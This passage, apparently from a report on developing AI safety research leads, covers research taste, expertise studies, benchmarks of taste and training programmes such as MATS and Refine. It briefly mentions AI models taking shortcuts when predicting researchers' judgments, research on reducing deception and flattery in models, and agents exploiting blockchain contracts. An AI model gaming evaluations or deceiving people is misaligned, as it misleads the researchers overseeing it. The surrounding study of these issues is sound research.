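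If the burden of knowledge delays careers in old fields, a new field should have young leaders, and physics is the best example. In *Age Dynamics in Scientific Creativity*, Jones and Weinberg (2011) studied 525 Nobel laureates in physics, chemistry and medicine. The share of physics laureates who did their prizewinning work by age 30 peaked at 31% in 1923. The share who did it by 40 peaked at 78% in 1934 and had fallen to 19% by 2000. Both peaks came while physicists were developing quantum mechanics or just after, and chemistry and medicine had no comparable peaks.

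Older knowledge mattered less in physics during those years. Werner Heisenberg nearly failed his doctoral exams at 21 because he knew little classical electromagnetism, and at 23 he worked out the first version of quantum mechanics, which earned him a Nobel Prize. Jones and Weinberg also measured the age of the work cited in each year's most-cited papers, and found that physicists' reliance on recent work peaked in about 1935. Individual physicists changed their habits in the same way, so the shift did not come only from new people entering the field.

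Theory was also part of the pattern. Theorists did their great work 4.4 years earlier in life than experimenters, and theory's share of prizewinning physics peaked in 1933. This fits alignment less well, because Silva and Oduro put only 37 of their 2,182 safety papers under agent foundations and alignment theory, and most of the rest are experimental. But Jones and Weinberg find the same rise and fall of young achievement in physics among experimenters alone, so young researchers can also do well in a field that isn't theoretical.

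Alignment resembles the physics of the 1920s in that its objects of study are new. Someone who began in 2021 could start working on large language models at nearly the same time as everyone else. Knowledge of earlier AI systems still helped older scientists, but less than 15 years in cell biology helps a biologist. Nanda's four years covered a large part of his subfield's history.

If Jones is right, this advantage will shrink as the field grows. In 2020, a newcomer could have read every safety paper at Silva and Oduro's ten conferences by reading fewer than one a week. In 2025, keeping up would have meant reading more than three every day. Many of those papers are surely not worth reading, but judging which ones are is part of a lead's job. AI may offset some of the burden. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that language models greatly speed up learning a field, and he recommends them for finding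 earlier work and testing one's understanding of a paper. He makes a weaker case that they help people learn to choose projects.

Jones and Weinberg show that these things moved together, but they say they have not identified the causes. Heisenberg's work at 23 also shows only that a young person can have a field-changing idea. It doesn't show that he could have led a team, which would have meant coaching four juniors, turning down their weaker projects and answering for their results. People can contribute early in new fields because there is less to learn, but they may still need the usual time to learn to supervise others, and fast growth can put them in charge before then. In that case, an early promotion is as much a result of the shortage as a sign that leads develop quickly.

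### The people the careers leave out

Nanda, Hobbhahn, Hoogland and Thiergart are visible because they succeeded. Three of the four were in one MATS cohort of 58 people. If nobody else in it became a research lead, the share was about 5%, half the p in the starting assumptions. Others may well have, so 5% is a minimum for that cohort, and admission to MATS was already selective. The outcomes of all 58 are more useful for planning a career than those of the three.

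Established sciences have the same problem on a much larger scale. *Publish or Perish* (2023), which examined 5.6 million biomedical articles from three decades, found that the quality of researchers' work falls steadily over their careers, but that this is easy to miss because more capable researchers keep publishing longer. Bruce Weinberg, who worked on the study, explains in Ohio State University's *Scientists hit their creative peak early in their careers* that the least innovative young scientists tend to drop out. Those who remain 20 or 30 years later look impressive partly because the others have left.

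The same could be true of alignment. If people with eight years' experience have better judgment than people with two, part of the reason may be that those with poor judgment left in years three to seven. Eight years of training would then improve a newcomer's judgment less than the comparison suggests. Biomedical papers are only a rough guide here, since their citation counts don't measure how well a person leads others.

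In a young field, the estimate of T itself is also biased downward. Suppose that half of all future leads need three years to develop and the other half need nine, so that the true average is six. If the field grows by 21% a year, 56% of its members entered at least three years ago but only 18% entered at least nine years ago. About three-quarters of today's leads would then be fast developers, and the average for current leads would be 4.5 years. A survey of current leads would miss most of the slow developers because they would not have become leads yet.

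To avoid this bias, a researcher would have to follow everyone who entered in a given year, including those who left, for long enough for the slow ones to become research leads. The 58 people from the winter of 2022–23 won't have had ten years to do so until early 2033.

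## Can the judgment of a research lead be taught?

Experienced research leads may have learned their judgment, or they may have had it from the start and stayed in the field while people without it left. If people can learn judgment, better teaching would shorten the time it takes to become a lead or raise the share of mentees who get there. If judgment is mostly a fixed ability, the field can only get better at finding people who already have it.

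Neel Nanda thinks people mostly learn research taste, although he grants that talent matters. He uses the term for any judgment in a project where there is no obvious way to find the right answer, such as choosing the problem or deciding whether an odd result deserves another week of work.

Nanda divides taste into four parts. The first is intuition, the quick feeling that an idea is promising or a dead end. The second is a conceptual framework, meaning enough knowledge of the subject to explain why an idea should work or fail. For interpretability, that includes how language models are built and what the standard techniques can detect. The third is a strategic picture of which problems matter and what others have tried. The fourth is conviction, which keeps a researcher going when experiments fail. Conviction causes trouble because researchers usually develop it before good intuitions. Nanda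 often mentors people who are too attached to flawed ideas, and he finds that seeing a few of those ideas fail helps a lot.

He compares learning taste to training a neural network, which starts out bad and improves with data. How fast a person improves therefore depends on how quickly they find out whether they were right. *TastyBench* (Mahajan et al., 2025) divides taste into strategic taste, which is choosing a problem to work on, and tactical taste, which is choosing how to work on it. In the invented project about AI agents' reports, holding the length constant was a tactical choice, which the next scores soon tested. Studying approval training at all was a strategic choice, which only developers' later use of the result could test.

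A hypothetical example illustrates how much this slows learning. Suppose a researcher runs three experiments a week for three years and finishes a project every four months. She gets feedback on about 450 experiments but only nine projects. Suppose also that 40% of projects succeed when chosen by someone with good strategic taste, and 20% when chosen by someone with poor taste. Someone with good taste will have at least three successes in nine projects about 77% of the time, and someone with poor taste about 26% of the time. After three years, neither the researcher nor her employer can be confident whether her taste is good or poor. A lead who supervises ten projects a year sees more outcomes in one year than this researcher saw from her own projects in three, so some of this judgment may develop only after a person starts to lead.

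Nanda recommends ways to learn more from each piece of feedback. Before asking a mentor which of two experiments to run, the mentee should predict the answer and the reasons for it. If the mentor disagrees, the mentee should find out what the mentor knew or noticed, then repeat the argument back until the mentor agrees that it is right. People reading a paper can guess its method and results before they get to them. Beginners should do projects of one to five days, so that a failure takes up little time, and then spend at least an hour working out what went wrong in each. For longer work, he suggests sprints of a week or two, after which researchers drop the project by default unless it looks truly promising.

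Nanda's evidence is his own experience as a researcher and mentor. He was surprised by how much difference a weekly meeting made, and he reports that people new to interpretability often publish at a top conference after a few months of mentoring. Those papers are weak evidence that the mentees have learned to choose problems, because he tells beginners to take a problem from a mentor until they develop their own taste. A mentee who learns to predict a mentor's answers will also pick up the mentor's mistakes, and Nanda warns that many mentors aren't great researchers.

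### When experience produces skill

Practice helps only if there is a pattern to learn. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein wrote *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) after studying intuition from opposite sides. Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuition goes wrong, while Klein had studied firefighters and other experts whose intuitions were often very good. They expected to disagree but found that they mostly agreed. They adopted the economist Herbert Simon's idea that skilled intuition is a form of recognition. Something in the situation reminds an expert of patterns stored in memory, and the memory supplies the answer.

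People can develop skilled intuition only if their environment contains reliable clues to what will happen and they have enough opportunity to learn those clues. Chess meets both conditions. So does poker, although luck decides many hands, because a player who makes better bets wins more over time. Long-term political forecasting fails the first condition. In a study that ran for about fifteen years, experts were no better at predicting events far in the future than untrained people who read newspapers.

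Kahneman and Klein also describe how researchers turned an unspoken skill into lessons. Nurses in neonatal intensive care could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, but at first they couldn't say how. Researchers asked them about particular babies and worked out which signs they had noticed. Some of the signs weren't in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. The researchers then built a training programme for new nurses, which spread widely through the profession. Its wide use doesn't show how much it improved anyone's judgment, but the case suggests that an expert who can't explain a judgment may be able to pass it on with help. Someone could interview research leads in the same way about particular projects they dropped or kept. Nanda's advice to question a mentor about surprising answers is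 an informal version of this.

The nurses' method worked because a blood test soon showed whether a baby was ill. In alignment, the next experiment can settle a tactical question in much the same way, but feedback on strategic judgment is much worse. Nanda's own subfield, interpretability, is an example. Many researchers there worked on sparse autoencoders, a method for splitting the activity inside a model into parts that people can understand. By September 2025 Nanda thought the method hadn't been the breakthrough he had hoped for, and he described the run of papers making small improvements to it, including some he had worked on, as a fad. He thinks such fads typically last a year or so. A newcomer who followed the best expert advice could have spent all that time on work that the same experts later advised against.

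Much alignment research is about how future AI systems will behave, so researchers get little feedback on it, because no one can check a claim about a system that doesn't exist yet. Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, expect research on such questions to contain systematic errors that nobody detects, whether people or AI agents do it. Human researchers share biases, so they may agree with each other and still miss the errors.

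Feedback can also be misleading. Kahneman and Klein describe an early 20th-century doctor who often sensed which patients on his ward were about to get typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands, so he infected them and made his own predictions come true. A respected research lead could deceive herself in a milder way. If she calls a direction promising, strong people join it because she said so, and they write good papers on it. She then takes the papers as proof of her judgment, although the same people might have done as well or better on something else.

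Confidence doesn't help sort good intuitions from bad ones. As a young army psychologist, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but he still felt as strongly as before that he knew each candidate.

Leads may still have strategic skill. Kahneman and Klein cite a review by James Shanteau that lists physicists and mathematicians among the professionals who develop expertise, and intelligence analysts and personnel selectors among those who perform poorly even with experience. Alignment researchers resemble physicists when they run experiments and intelligence analysts when they forecast the behaviour of AI systems several years ahead. Kahneman and Klein think it is normal for professionals to be expert in some of their tasks and not in others. Auditors,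 for example, are better at judging accounts receivable than at spotting signs of fraud. A lead may therefore have excellent judgment about experiments but little about research agendas, and a colleague who has seen only her experiments could easily assume that she is good at both.

### A stable ability

*Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (Sinatra, Wang and colleagues, 2016) found no improvement in scientists' work over their careers, though one might expect some if judgment improved with experience. The study covered 2,887 physicists who had published for at least 20 years, and measured each paper's impact by its citations after ten years. A physicist's most-cited paper was equally likely to be the first, the last or any one in between. Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize for his first paper, while the chemist John Fenn did his prizewinning work late in life. Scientists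 are more likely to publish their most-cited paper early or in mid-career, but only because they write more papers then.

Sinatra and colleagues explain this pattern with a simple formula. The impact of a paper is

c = Q × p,

where p is the potential of the project and Q is a number that belongs to the scientist. Each scientist draws p at random from a distribution that is the same for everyone, and then multiplies it by their own Q. A scientist with a Q of 4 will get four times as many citations from a given project as a scientist with a Q of 1. Neither can count on a hit, because both may draw a poor project.

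The formula separates luck from persistent differences between scientists. On a logarithmic scale, multiplication becomes addition, so the variance of a paper's impact is the variance due to luck plus the variance due to Q. Sinatra and colleagues estimate these at 0.93 and 0.21. Differences in Q therefore account for 0.21 / (0.93 + 0.21), or about 18%, of the variation in the impact of single papers. Luck accounts for the rest, but it averages out over a scientist's papers while Q stays constant. If we average 20 papers per scientist, the variance due to luck falls to 0.93 / 20, and Q accounts for about 82% of the variation.

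To see whether Q changes, Sinatra and colleagues took 823 physicists with at least 50 papers each and compared the first half of their papers with the second. For 95% of them, the difference in Q was no larger than chance would produce. The researchers could also use Q estimated from the first 20 papers to predict a standard measure of citations well into the career for 71% of scientists, within the model's margin of error. Ranking physicists by Q picked out Nobel laureates better than ranking them by total citations or number of papers.

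This looks like strong evidence for selection over teaching. An employer who accepted it would look for people with high Q rather than try to raise it.

One of several problems with that conclusion is that Q doesn't separate skill at choosing problems from skill at solving them. Suppose a scientist is no better than average at carrying out projects, but always finds problems with twice the usual potential. Each of her papers has an impact of Q × 2p, which is the same as 2Q × p. Fitting the formula to her papers would therefore give her twice the usual Q and treat her problems as drawn at random, like everyone else's. Q combines strategic taste, the ability most in question here, with all her other abilities.

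"Everything else" may include things that aren't abilities. In Northeastern University's *New study*, Roberta Sinatra said that Q "is not a measure of the quality of a scientist." It measures how other scientists perceive someone's output, and may reflect where the person studied and worked, or their gender. A good first post at a famous university could give a scientist a lasting advantage that looks like talent. Sinatra and colleagues tested several possible reasons for the differences in Q, but none explained them.

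The test of stability also can't reliably detect moderate improvement in one person. For a physicist with 50 papers, each half contains 25, and chance alone could make the two estimates of Q differ by a factor of about 1.7, so the test would usually miss a 50% improvement in judgment. If nearly everyone improved that much, Sinatra and colleagues would probably have seen an upward drift, but they saw none. People could still improve during the first half of their careers, though. A productive physicist takes years to write 25 papers, and the early ones often reflect a supervisor's choice of problem. A person who learned good judgment during the PhD and kept it for 30 years would have a stable Q.

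Everyone in the sample had also worked in physics for at least 20 years, so the study would miss anyone who left sooner because they failed to learn. And the formula doesn't measure how well someone coaches juniors or stops their weaker projects, which are a large part of a lead's job.

For alignment, the most useful result may be that it takes about 20 papers to estimate Q with an error below 10%. A newcomer who has finished a fellowship may have one or two. With three, by the same arithmetic as before, Q would account for only about 40% of the variation in their average impact. So even if ability were fixed and a committee could see citations ten years ahead, it would still misjudge many people at this stage.

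### Why a good mentor's record proves little

The mentees of a successful lead often seem to do well, but selection alone could explain this. Suppose that 100 people apply to work with a lead, and that 20 of them would become research leads wherever they went. She admits ten people and, because she is good at spotting talent, six of them come from those 20. Six of her ten mentees become leads, compared with 14 of the 90 she rejected (about 16%), so her mentees succeed almost four times as often even though she has taught them nothing.

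Mentoring could also increase the number of research leads without improving anyone's judgment. A mentee gets a recommendation, introductions and a share of the mentor's reputation. Employers who told MATS that they relied on trusted colleagues' recommendations would be more likely to hire the mentee, who could then get the experience needed to lead.

A better comparison would be between applicants just above and just below the cut-off. If a programme admits its top 50 applicants, those ranked 45th to 50th are probably much like those ranked 51st to 56th. A large difference between the two groups a few years later would mostly be due to the programme. To find out whether it taught judgment in particular, the programme would have to test both groups' judgment before and after.

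MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* describes a test in which applicants evaluate a hypothetical research direction and receive a score. About 394 of roughly 600 late-stage applicants to the empirical part of MATS's summer 2026 programme took it. MATS used the test to examine how mentors rank applicants, so agreement between scores and rankings would show that the test captures what mentors like. Giving it again to fellows and rejected applicants a year later would help show what people learn. The test would also need to measure research judgment well, which is hard.

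### Do experienced researchers agree?

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tried to measure one part of strategic judgment, the ability to tell a good research proposal from a bad one. They recruited ten AI safety researchers with six months to four years of experience. An AI model wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 research questions. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5 and said how confident they were. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

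Baig and colleagues checked how often a researcher's preference between two proposals matched those of the two researchers in the other pair, who had not taken part in the discussion. Guessing would produce a match about 50% of the time.

| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
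| All | 53% | 49% |

The researchers' first judgments predicted what another experienced researcher would think barely better than a coin toss. Discussion didn't improve agreement overall. Only researchers who were still strongly confident afterwards agreed with outsiders clearly more often than chance. Even their rise from 59% to 68% could be luck, since it is based on 76 comparisons before discussion and 65 after.

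To build a benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals that one strongly confident researcher had scored at least two points apart. This left 92 pairs, and they estimate that other researchers agree with the chosen answer 77% of the time. When the benchmark came out, the best AI model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60%, and most other models did no better than chance. Because the pairs were selected for being clear, the 77% figure doesn't show how accurately experienced researchers can rank ordinary proposals.

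From recordings of the discussions, Baig and colleagues traced 17% of disagreements to one person misreading the proposal and 9% to one person not knowing about earlier work. Better reading and more knowledge can fix these, and a mentor can help with both. Another 23% came from different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new cases, and researchers could settle some of these by running experiments. A further 21% came from giving different weights to importance, novelty and the chance of success. A mentor's greater experience can't settle a disagreement about weights, though the mentor could at most persuade a mentee to adopt the same ones.

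The set-up probably made agreement harder. Researchers had 90 minutes for 15 proposals, or six minutes each, and sometimes judged proposals outside their own areas. When *TASTE* was announced on the forum LessWrong, one reader doubted that this was enough time for a considered opinion. All the proposals also came from the same AI system, so many may have been about equally good. A research lead choosing a project for her team spends far longer deciding and knows her subject. Her choice may be much better than these scores suggest, but that is harder to test.

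A high score on TASTE would show that someone agrees with other researchers, who could all be wrong. Baig and colleagues noticed a related problem when they gave AI models examples of the researchers' past judgments. The models often looked for shortcuts, such as which techniques a particular researcher tended to like. A human mentee who practises predicting a mentor's answers could do the same.

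Citations are an alternative measure of taste that doesn't require anyone to agree in advance. Mahajan and colleagues tested whether AI models could predict how quickly papers would gain citations, and found that the models did badly. The researchers also suspect that citations are a flawed measure of taste. In a young field, papers on a fad can collect citations quickly.

### What AI can already do

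Tactical taste is easier to measure, because an experiment either improves a result or doesn't. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave people and AI models eight research tasks, such as selecting training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. Each participant described experiments, and a separate AI agent coded and ran them, so programming skill made little difference. Everyone had 40 hours of computing time on one chip. Twenty-four human experts took part, with at least two on each task, and the best human attempt at each task became the standard.

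Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that experts needed 2.3 times as much computing time as the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, to reach the same results (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). A run cost about $280 for the model and about $9,100 for an expert. So people can no longer assume that they design experiments better than AI does, at least when a task has a clear score.

On four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn didn't tell two models how they would be scored, so the models had to work out their own way to measure progress. Their efficiency roughly halved. With so few tasks, the drop could be due to chance, and the experts hadn't tried the harder version. But the drop fits Kahneman and Klein's view that good feedback is a large part of what makes judgment skilled.

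The experts were still better at telling whether a result was real. In the records that Jaffe and Sherburn read, the strongest people first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. One of the best models, Claude Fable 5.1, rarely repeated an experiment. Repeating runs to measure this variation is a part of taste that needs no special talent, and a mentor can teach the habit in an afternoon.

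Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, compared AI with people on alignment itself. They chose ten known faults in AI models with existing tests, including deception and flattery. Teams of AI agents looked for training methods that would reduce each fault without making the model less capable. For seven of the faults, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety also proposed methods, spending up to eight hours on each idea. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average search of 6.4 hours. Six researchers' ideas for reducing deception closed an average of 20% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 85% for the AI, according to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*.

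These results don't show that the agents had better taste than the researchers. The agents tried about 150 methods for each fault and learned from every result, while the researchers submitted their ideas without seeing any scores. If human and AI ideas were equally good on average and equally varied, the best of 150 would be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average, compared with 1.0 for the best of four, roughly the number of human ideas per fault. Chen and colleagues say that this wasn't a direct comparison and that researchers at frontier labs might have done better.

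In a second experiment, which is harder to explain away, Chen and colleagues started 30 AI runs from a researcher's idea and let another 30 choose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. If the researchers had known which approaches were promising, their ideas should have given the agents a head start. But on problems like these, where a test takes half an hour and returns a number, a good first guess may help little because agents that search quickly can soon recover from a bad one.

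AI does less well at choosing among its own ideas. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) gave six AI models seven recent papers and had them propose small follow-up experiments, predict the results and rank the experiments before anyone ran them. A separate AI system then ran all 415 experiments, and AI judges rated 194 of them sound, valuable and new. The models' top-ranked experiments were better than a random pick, but there was no evidence that they were better than the experiment each model had written down first. Only 5% of the experiments opened a new direction. This is weaker evidence than the results on tactical taste, because the judges were also AI models and seven papers is a small sample.

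### The scarce part

Designing the next experiment looks like the part of taste that people can learn fastest, and AI can now do a good deal of it. Ideas aren't obviously scarce either. Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Anthropic, say in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that they have far more exciting directions than researchers to pursue them. That agrees with what MATS heard from labs in 2024.

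The scarce skill seems to be the judgment to decide which of those directions deserves years of work and to turn a vague worry into something a team can test. Chen and colleagues' agents never had to do this, because people had decided that deception and flattery were worth fixing and had built the tests that measured the agents' success. Kanke cites a 2026 assessment by the evaluation group METR that found no evidence that any of four frontier labs relied on AI agents to set research agendas.

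This judgment may also be less scarce than agreement about who has it. If ten experienced researchers hardly agree about proposals, a hiring manager who says that candidates lack taste may partly mean that they don't share the organisation's taste. Two organisations could each report a shortage while rejecting people the other would gladly hire. One could test this by asking both leads and rejected candidates to predict how a set of new research directions will turn out, then comparing their predictions with what happened several years later.

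AI agents could make strategic taste easier to learn. If a project that took four months takes two weeks, the researcher who finished nine projects in three years could finish about 78. She would have enough successes and failures to learn from, at least on questions that experiments can answer. The faster pace would help much less with questions about AI systems that nobody has built. And if newcomers leave all the experiments to agents, they may never get the hundreds of small surprises that, in Nanda's account, develop a researcher's intuition.

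## Do training programmes produce research leads?

Most training programmes in AI safety are apprenticeships, in which a newcomer carries out a mentor's project. This suits people who want to become research contributors. It may also start some of them towards becoming leads, since they can learn some of the reasons a good lead drops ideas by watching it happen. A programme designed to train leads would have to let participants choose a research direction and find out whether they chose well, and ideally put them in charge of someone else's work, but few programmes do any of this.

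In an apprenticeship, mentors decide which questions newcomers learn to research. Garg's *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* collects the projects that four programmes offered and treats each one as a bet on which areas to train the next researchers in. Doing such a project well shows that a fellow can work on a question a mentor has chosen, but not that she can choose a good one herself.

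### How MATS works

MATS publishes more about itself than most programmes do. By August 2026 it had 631 alumni and had worked with over 100 mentors since late 2021. It now takes about 120 fellows at a time, and in 2026 it began running three cohorts a year.

MATS selects its mentors first. For the winter of 2024–25, it recruited 12 advisers from labs, non-profits, think tanks and grantmakers, who rated prospective mentors out of 10 and suggested how many fellows each should have. MATS generally accepted anyone with an average of 7 or more. It also took some people rated between 5 and 7, so that the advisers' preferences would not exclude less popular research areas.

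Applicants who want to do experimental work then take tests of research taste and technical skill and rank the mentors they would like to work with. Mentors interview and rank the applicants, and MATS uses both rankings to match them.

The main MATS programme lasts 12 weeks, usually in Berkeley or London. Fellows choose a project with their mentor in the early weeks, write a research plan and present a poster at the end, according to MATS (2026). A research manager checks in regularly and helps when a project stalls. Fellows can then apply to stay for another 6 to 12 months. The decision depends on the mentor's endorsement and a blind review of the plan and poster. About three-quarters of fellows continue, and MATS expects them to work with considerable autonomy.

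The average fellow therefore spends more time in the extension than in the 12-week main programme. If three-quarters of fellows stay for six more months, the average fellow spends 3 months in the main programme and 0.75 × 6 = 4.5 months in the extension, which is 60% of the total. MATS gives the same percentage. With 12-month extensions it would be 75%. If fellows learn to direct their own research at MATS, they probably do most of that learning after the first 12 weeks.

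### Jobs, founders and leads

MATS reported that 80% of alumni who finished before 2025 were working directly in AI safety or security, and that 10% had co-founded active AI safety start-ups. Its later figures, for alumni who finished before 2026, are 75% and 10%. The later group includes people who finished in 2025 and have had less time to find work, so the fall from 80% doesn't show that the programme got worse.

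These are good employment figures, but they don't measure how many alumni are leads, because a person who sets the direction for a team of ten and a person who runs its experiments both count as working in AI safety. MATS reported more detail on the 36 fellows in its extension after the winter 2023–24 programme. Within five months of finishing, 61% were working full-time on AI safety. A third were doing independent research, 22% were on a PhD and 6% were at technical safety organisations, while 17% had not yet found a job. None of these categories separates leads from contributors, and few people could have become leads in five months anyway.

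The share of co-founders is a closer measure, but it includes some founders who run an organisation without directing its research. Their number will probably grow, because in autumn 2026 MATS opened a track for founders and organisers that doesn't require a research background. The share also leaves out people who become leads at existing employers. Joseph Bloom, whom Neel Nanda mentored at MATS, is now head of model transparency at the AI Security Institute, which makes him a lead but would not by itself make him a co-founder. MATS has also changed its description of the 10%. In January 2026 it counted people who had co-founded "AI safety organizations or research teams", a wider group than founders of start-ups.

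Even a correct count of leads would not show how much the programme contributed, because it may have selected people who would have become leads anyway. The same problem applies to an individual mentor's record. The MATS alumni survey in the third quarter of 2025 was voluntary and had 123 respondents. MATS warns that successful alumni were more likely to answer, and that their opinions about what caused their success are not a controlled estimate of the programme's effect.

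Kidd has argued that the right comparison is with junior researchers who get a grant and move to a research hub, hoping to find a mentor there. This is sensible because promising people rarely do nothing when MATS turns them down. But the comparison requires data on how those junior researchers fare, and the survey covered only alumni.

Marius Hobbhahn says on MATS's home page that Apollo Research "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS." He explains that founders need to know and trust each other, and that the programme let people watch one another's research without committing to anything. In a 2024 survey by MATS, 82% of alumni said their peers were the most valuable part of the programme or a significant part of its value, compared with 72% for mentorship. So a programme may produce founders mainly by introducing them to each other.

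### Refine's search for new agendas

In 2022 Adam Shimi, who worked at the London AI safety company Conjecture, set out to produce Connectors. He thought nobody was training people to develop original research agendas, and his launch announcement contrasted his programme, Refine, with apprenticeships such as MATS. Refine paid fellows to spend three months in London, with no assigned agenda and no obligation to work on Conjecture's ideas. They were to spend one month studying the alignment problem and existing approaches to it, and two months inventing and testing research ideas, discarding most of them, until one seemed worth six more months of funding.

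Five people took part in Refine. In Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine*, Shimi concluded that none of them had produced the radically different agenda he was aiming for. Two were pursuing their own ideas, though these were not far from established approaches. One was still developing an idea, one had found a gap in the field's support for newcomers, and one felt they needed more training first. The fellows published about 25 posts on a forum for alignment research, and all said they would highly recommend the programme.

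Shimi blamed his own choices. He had advertised on the websites and chat groups of communities that already cared about AI risk, so he had no chance of recruiting a linguist or a sociologist. He thought an independent researcher needed to be eager to start at once, able to bear the emotional and financial strain, good at generating ideas and willing to drop them. Every fellow was weak on at least one of these. He had also spent too much time discussing two concepts of his own and giving feedback, when fellows needed an overview of the field and practice at finding flaws in theories.

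He also came to doubt the goal of training new people to find research directions. It left them to work out what would solve alignment, and he thought he had a better chance of making progress on that question himself. Conjecture did not plan a second cohort.

Refine is weak evidence that such programmes can't work. If each of the five fellows had a 10% chance of founding a new agenda, there would be a 59% chance (0.9⁵) that none of them did. Even with a 30% chance each, all five would fail about one time in six. Shimi also made his assessment within weeks of the programme's end, which is early for an agenda to take shape.

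Some new agendas came out of an apprenticeship. MATS's *Bridge, Anchor, and Incubation* lists developmental interpretability, the study of how a model's abilities form during training, among the agendas that began at MATS. Jesse Hoogland had joined Evan Hubinger's stream on deceptive AI, but while there he became interested in how models develop. He helped to organise two conferences, and the agenda grew from them. MATS also lists gradient routing, a way of confining what a model learns to chosen parts of its network, and work on sparse autoencoders. MATS chose these successes from among more than 600 alumni, but they suggest that people can find a direction of their own while officially working on someone else's.

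### Camps, fellowships and residencies

AI Safety Camp is unusual because relatively junior people lead its projects. Each lead proposes a project and recruits a small team. Recent camps have been part-time and online, and have lasted about three months. A participant in the 2022 camp, commenting on *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, thought the aim was to create a structure that works without established mentors, who are scarce.

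This gives the project's proposer practice at much of a lead's job, but she may get little expert criticism of the question itself. Another commenter, who had no particular evidence about the camp's quality, thought there was a better than 30% chance that funders had good reason not to support it in its form at the time. The camp survived and is one of the four programmes in Garg's collection.

The Astra Fellowship, run by the Berkeley research centre Constellation, and Anthropic's fellowship are more like MATS, since both last several months and match fellows with established researchers. In one project, fellows from MATS and Anthropic tested whether AI agents could exploit weaknesses in financial contracts that run on a blockchain. They assembled 405 contracts that attackers had exploited, and the agents found exploits worth $4.6 million in the most recent ones. The fellows clearly did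 demanding work, but an outsider can't tell from the result who thought of the question or decided how to measure success.

PIBBSS, now called Principles of Intelligence, recruits people from fields such as biology and philosophy and pairs them with alignment researchers for a summer. Fellows have more room to choose because they know a field that their mentors don't. Shimi thought its first cohort was more diverse than his, although it too struggled to attract social scientists. PIBBSS published a review of that first summer but left out the fellows' research results, so the review can't show whether anyone started a lasting agenda.

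MATS has moved towards longer, more independent work. Starting in early 2027, the MATS Residency will take up to 30 experienced researchers a year for 6 to 24 months. One track is for people from neighbouring fields. The Anchor track offers one or two years as a staff researcher, and MATS suggests it to people who want to expand their ideas without becoming managers. The Incubation track is for people who want to start a new agenda or an organisation. Its applicants must submit a 90-day plan and state in it when they would stop or change direction.

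| Programme | Length | Supervision | Who sets the direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS fellowship | 12 weeks, then 6–12 months for most | Mentor and research manager | Mentor and fellow |
| Refine | 3 months | Feedback from Shimi and others | Fellow |
| AI Safety Camp | About 3 months, part-time | The project's proposer | The project's proposer |
| Astra and Anthropic fellowships | Several months | Mentor | Mostly the mentor |
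| PIBBSS fellowship | A summer | Mentor from alignment | Fellow, with the mentor |
| MATS Residency | 6–24 months | Review every 12 weeks | Resident |

A panel of MATS staff and advisers will review each resident's work every 12 weeks and look for evidence of progress. Frequent reviews could push residents towards low-risk projects, because work on an unusual idea may produce little in three months. MATS seems aware of this risk and writes that it doesn't want an arbitrary publication schedule to get in the way. If the Residency does produce research leads, it will be hard to attribute this to the training, because MATS requires residents to have a substantial body of work before they arrive.

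Anthropic has a residency for people who are more senior still. It lasts from six weeks to six months and is for established technical leaders, according to cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026). Such a programme can bring leads into AI safety, but it hardly produces them, since its participants are already technical leaders.

Incubators look for founders, whether or not they are researchers. Kidd, in *AI safety undervalues founders*, agrees that many great founders succeed without help, but cites Y Combinator, the American start-up incubator, as evidence that support matters. Y Combinator's companies can find out fairly soon whether customers will pay. An incubator for alignment organisations can help a founder raise money and hire staff, but it has no equally quick way to test her choice of research direction.

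### Are there enough mentors?

In MATS's early years, one of its organisers reportedly said that a rival programme at MIT could not coexist with it, because only about 15 people could do this kind of mentoring. Others replied that people with moderate experience could also mentor, just as doctoral students often supervise undergraduates.

The reply has held up well on numbers. In the winter of 2023–24, 20 mentors supervised 63 fellows at MATS. For the following winter, 87 researchers applied to be mentors and asked for 223 fellows in total, when MATS expected to take 80. MATS accepted every mentor applicant in summer 2022, but only 27% for winter 2026. It now has about 100 mentors for each cohort of 120 fellows, although many mentors share fellows.

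This can be true even though employers told MATS that they had nobody to supervise juniors, because a MATS mentor takes on much less than an employer does. MATS pays the fellow and supplies a research manager, and the mentor's commitment can end after 12 weeks. A lead who is glad to talk to two fellows once a week may be unable to take on two more employees. An expanding fellowship can therefore leave more people competing for the same few supervised jobs.

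Mentor quality is a better reason for concern. In the 2024 survey, alumni got less from mentors who had little time for them or little experience of mentoring. MATS can now be selective about mentors, but a programme that took all 223 fellows would have had to use mentors whom the advisers rated lower.

A programme like MATS may develop leadership in its newer mentors as well as in its fellows, because a junior researcher who takes on two fellows is doing a small version of a lead's job. Nina Panickssery, for example, was a MATS fellow in summer 2023, joined Anthropic and has since mentored several cohorts of newcomers. Figures about alumni leave out this development unless the mentor was once a fellow.

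### Why three months is too short

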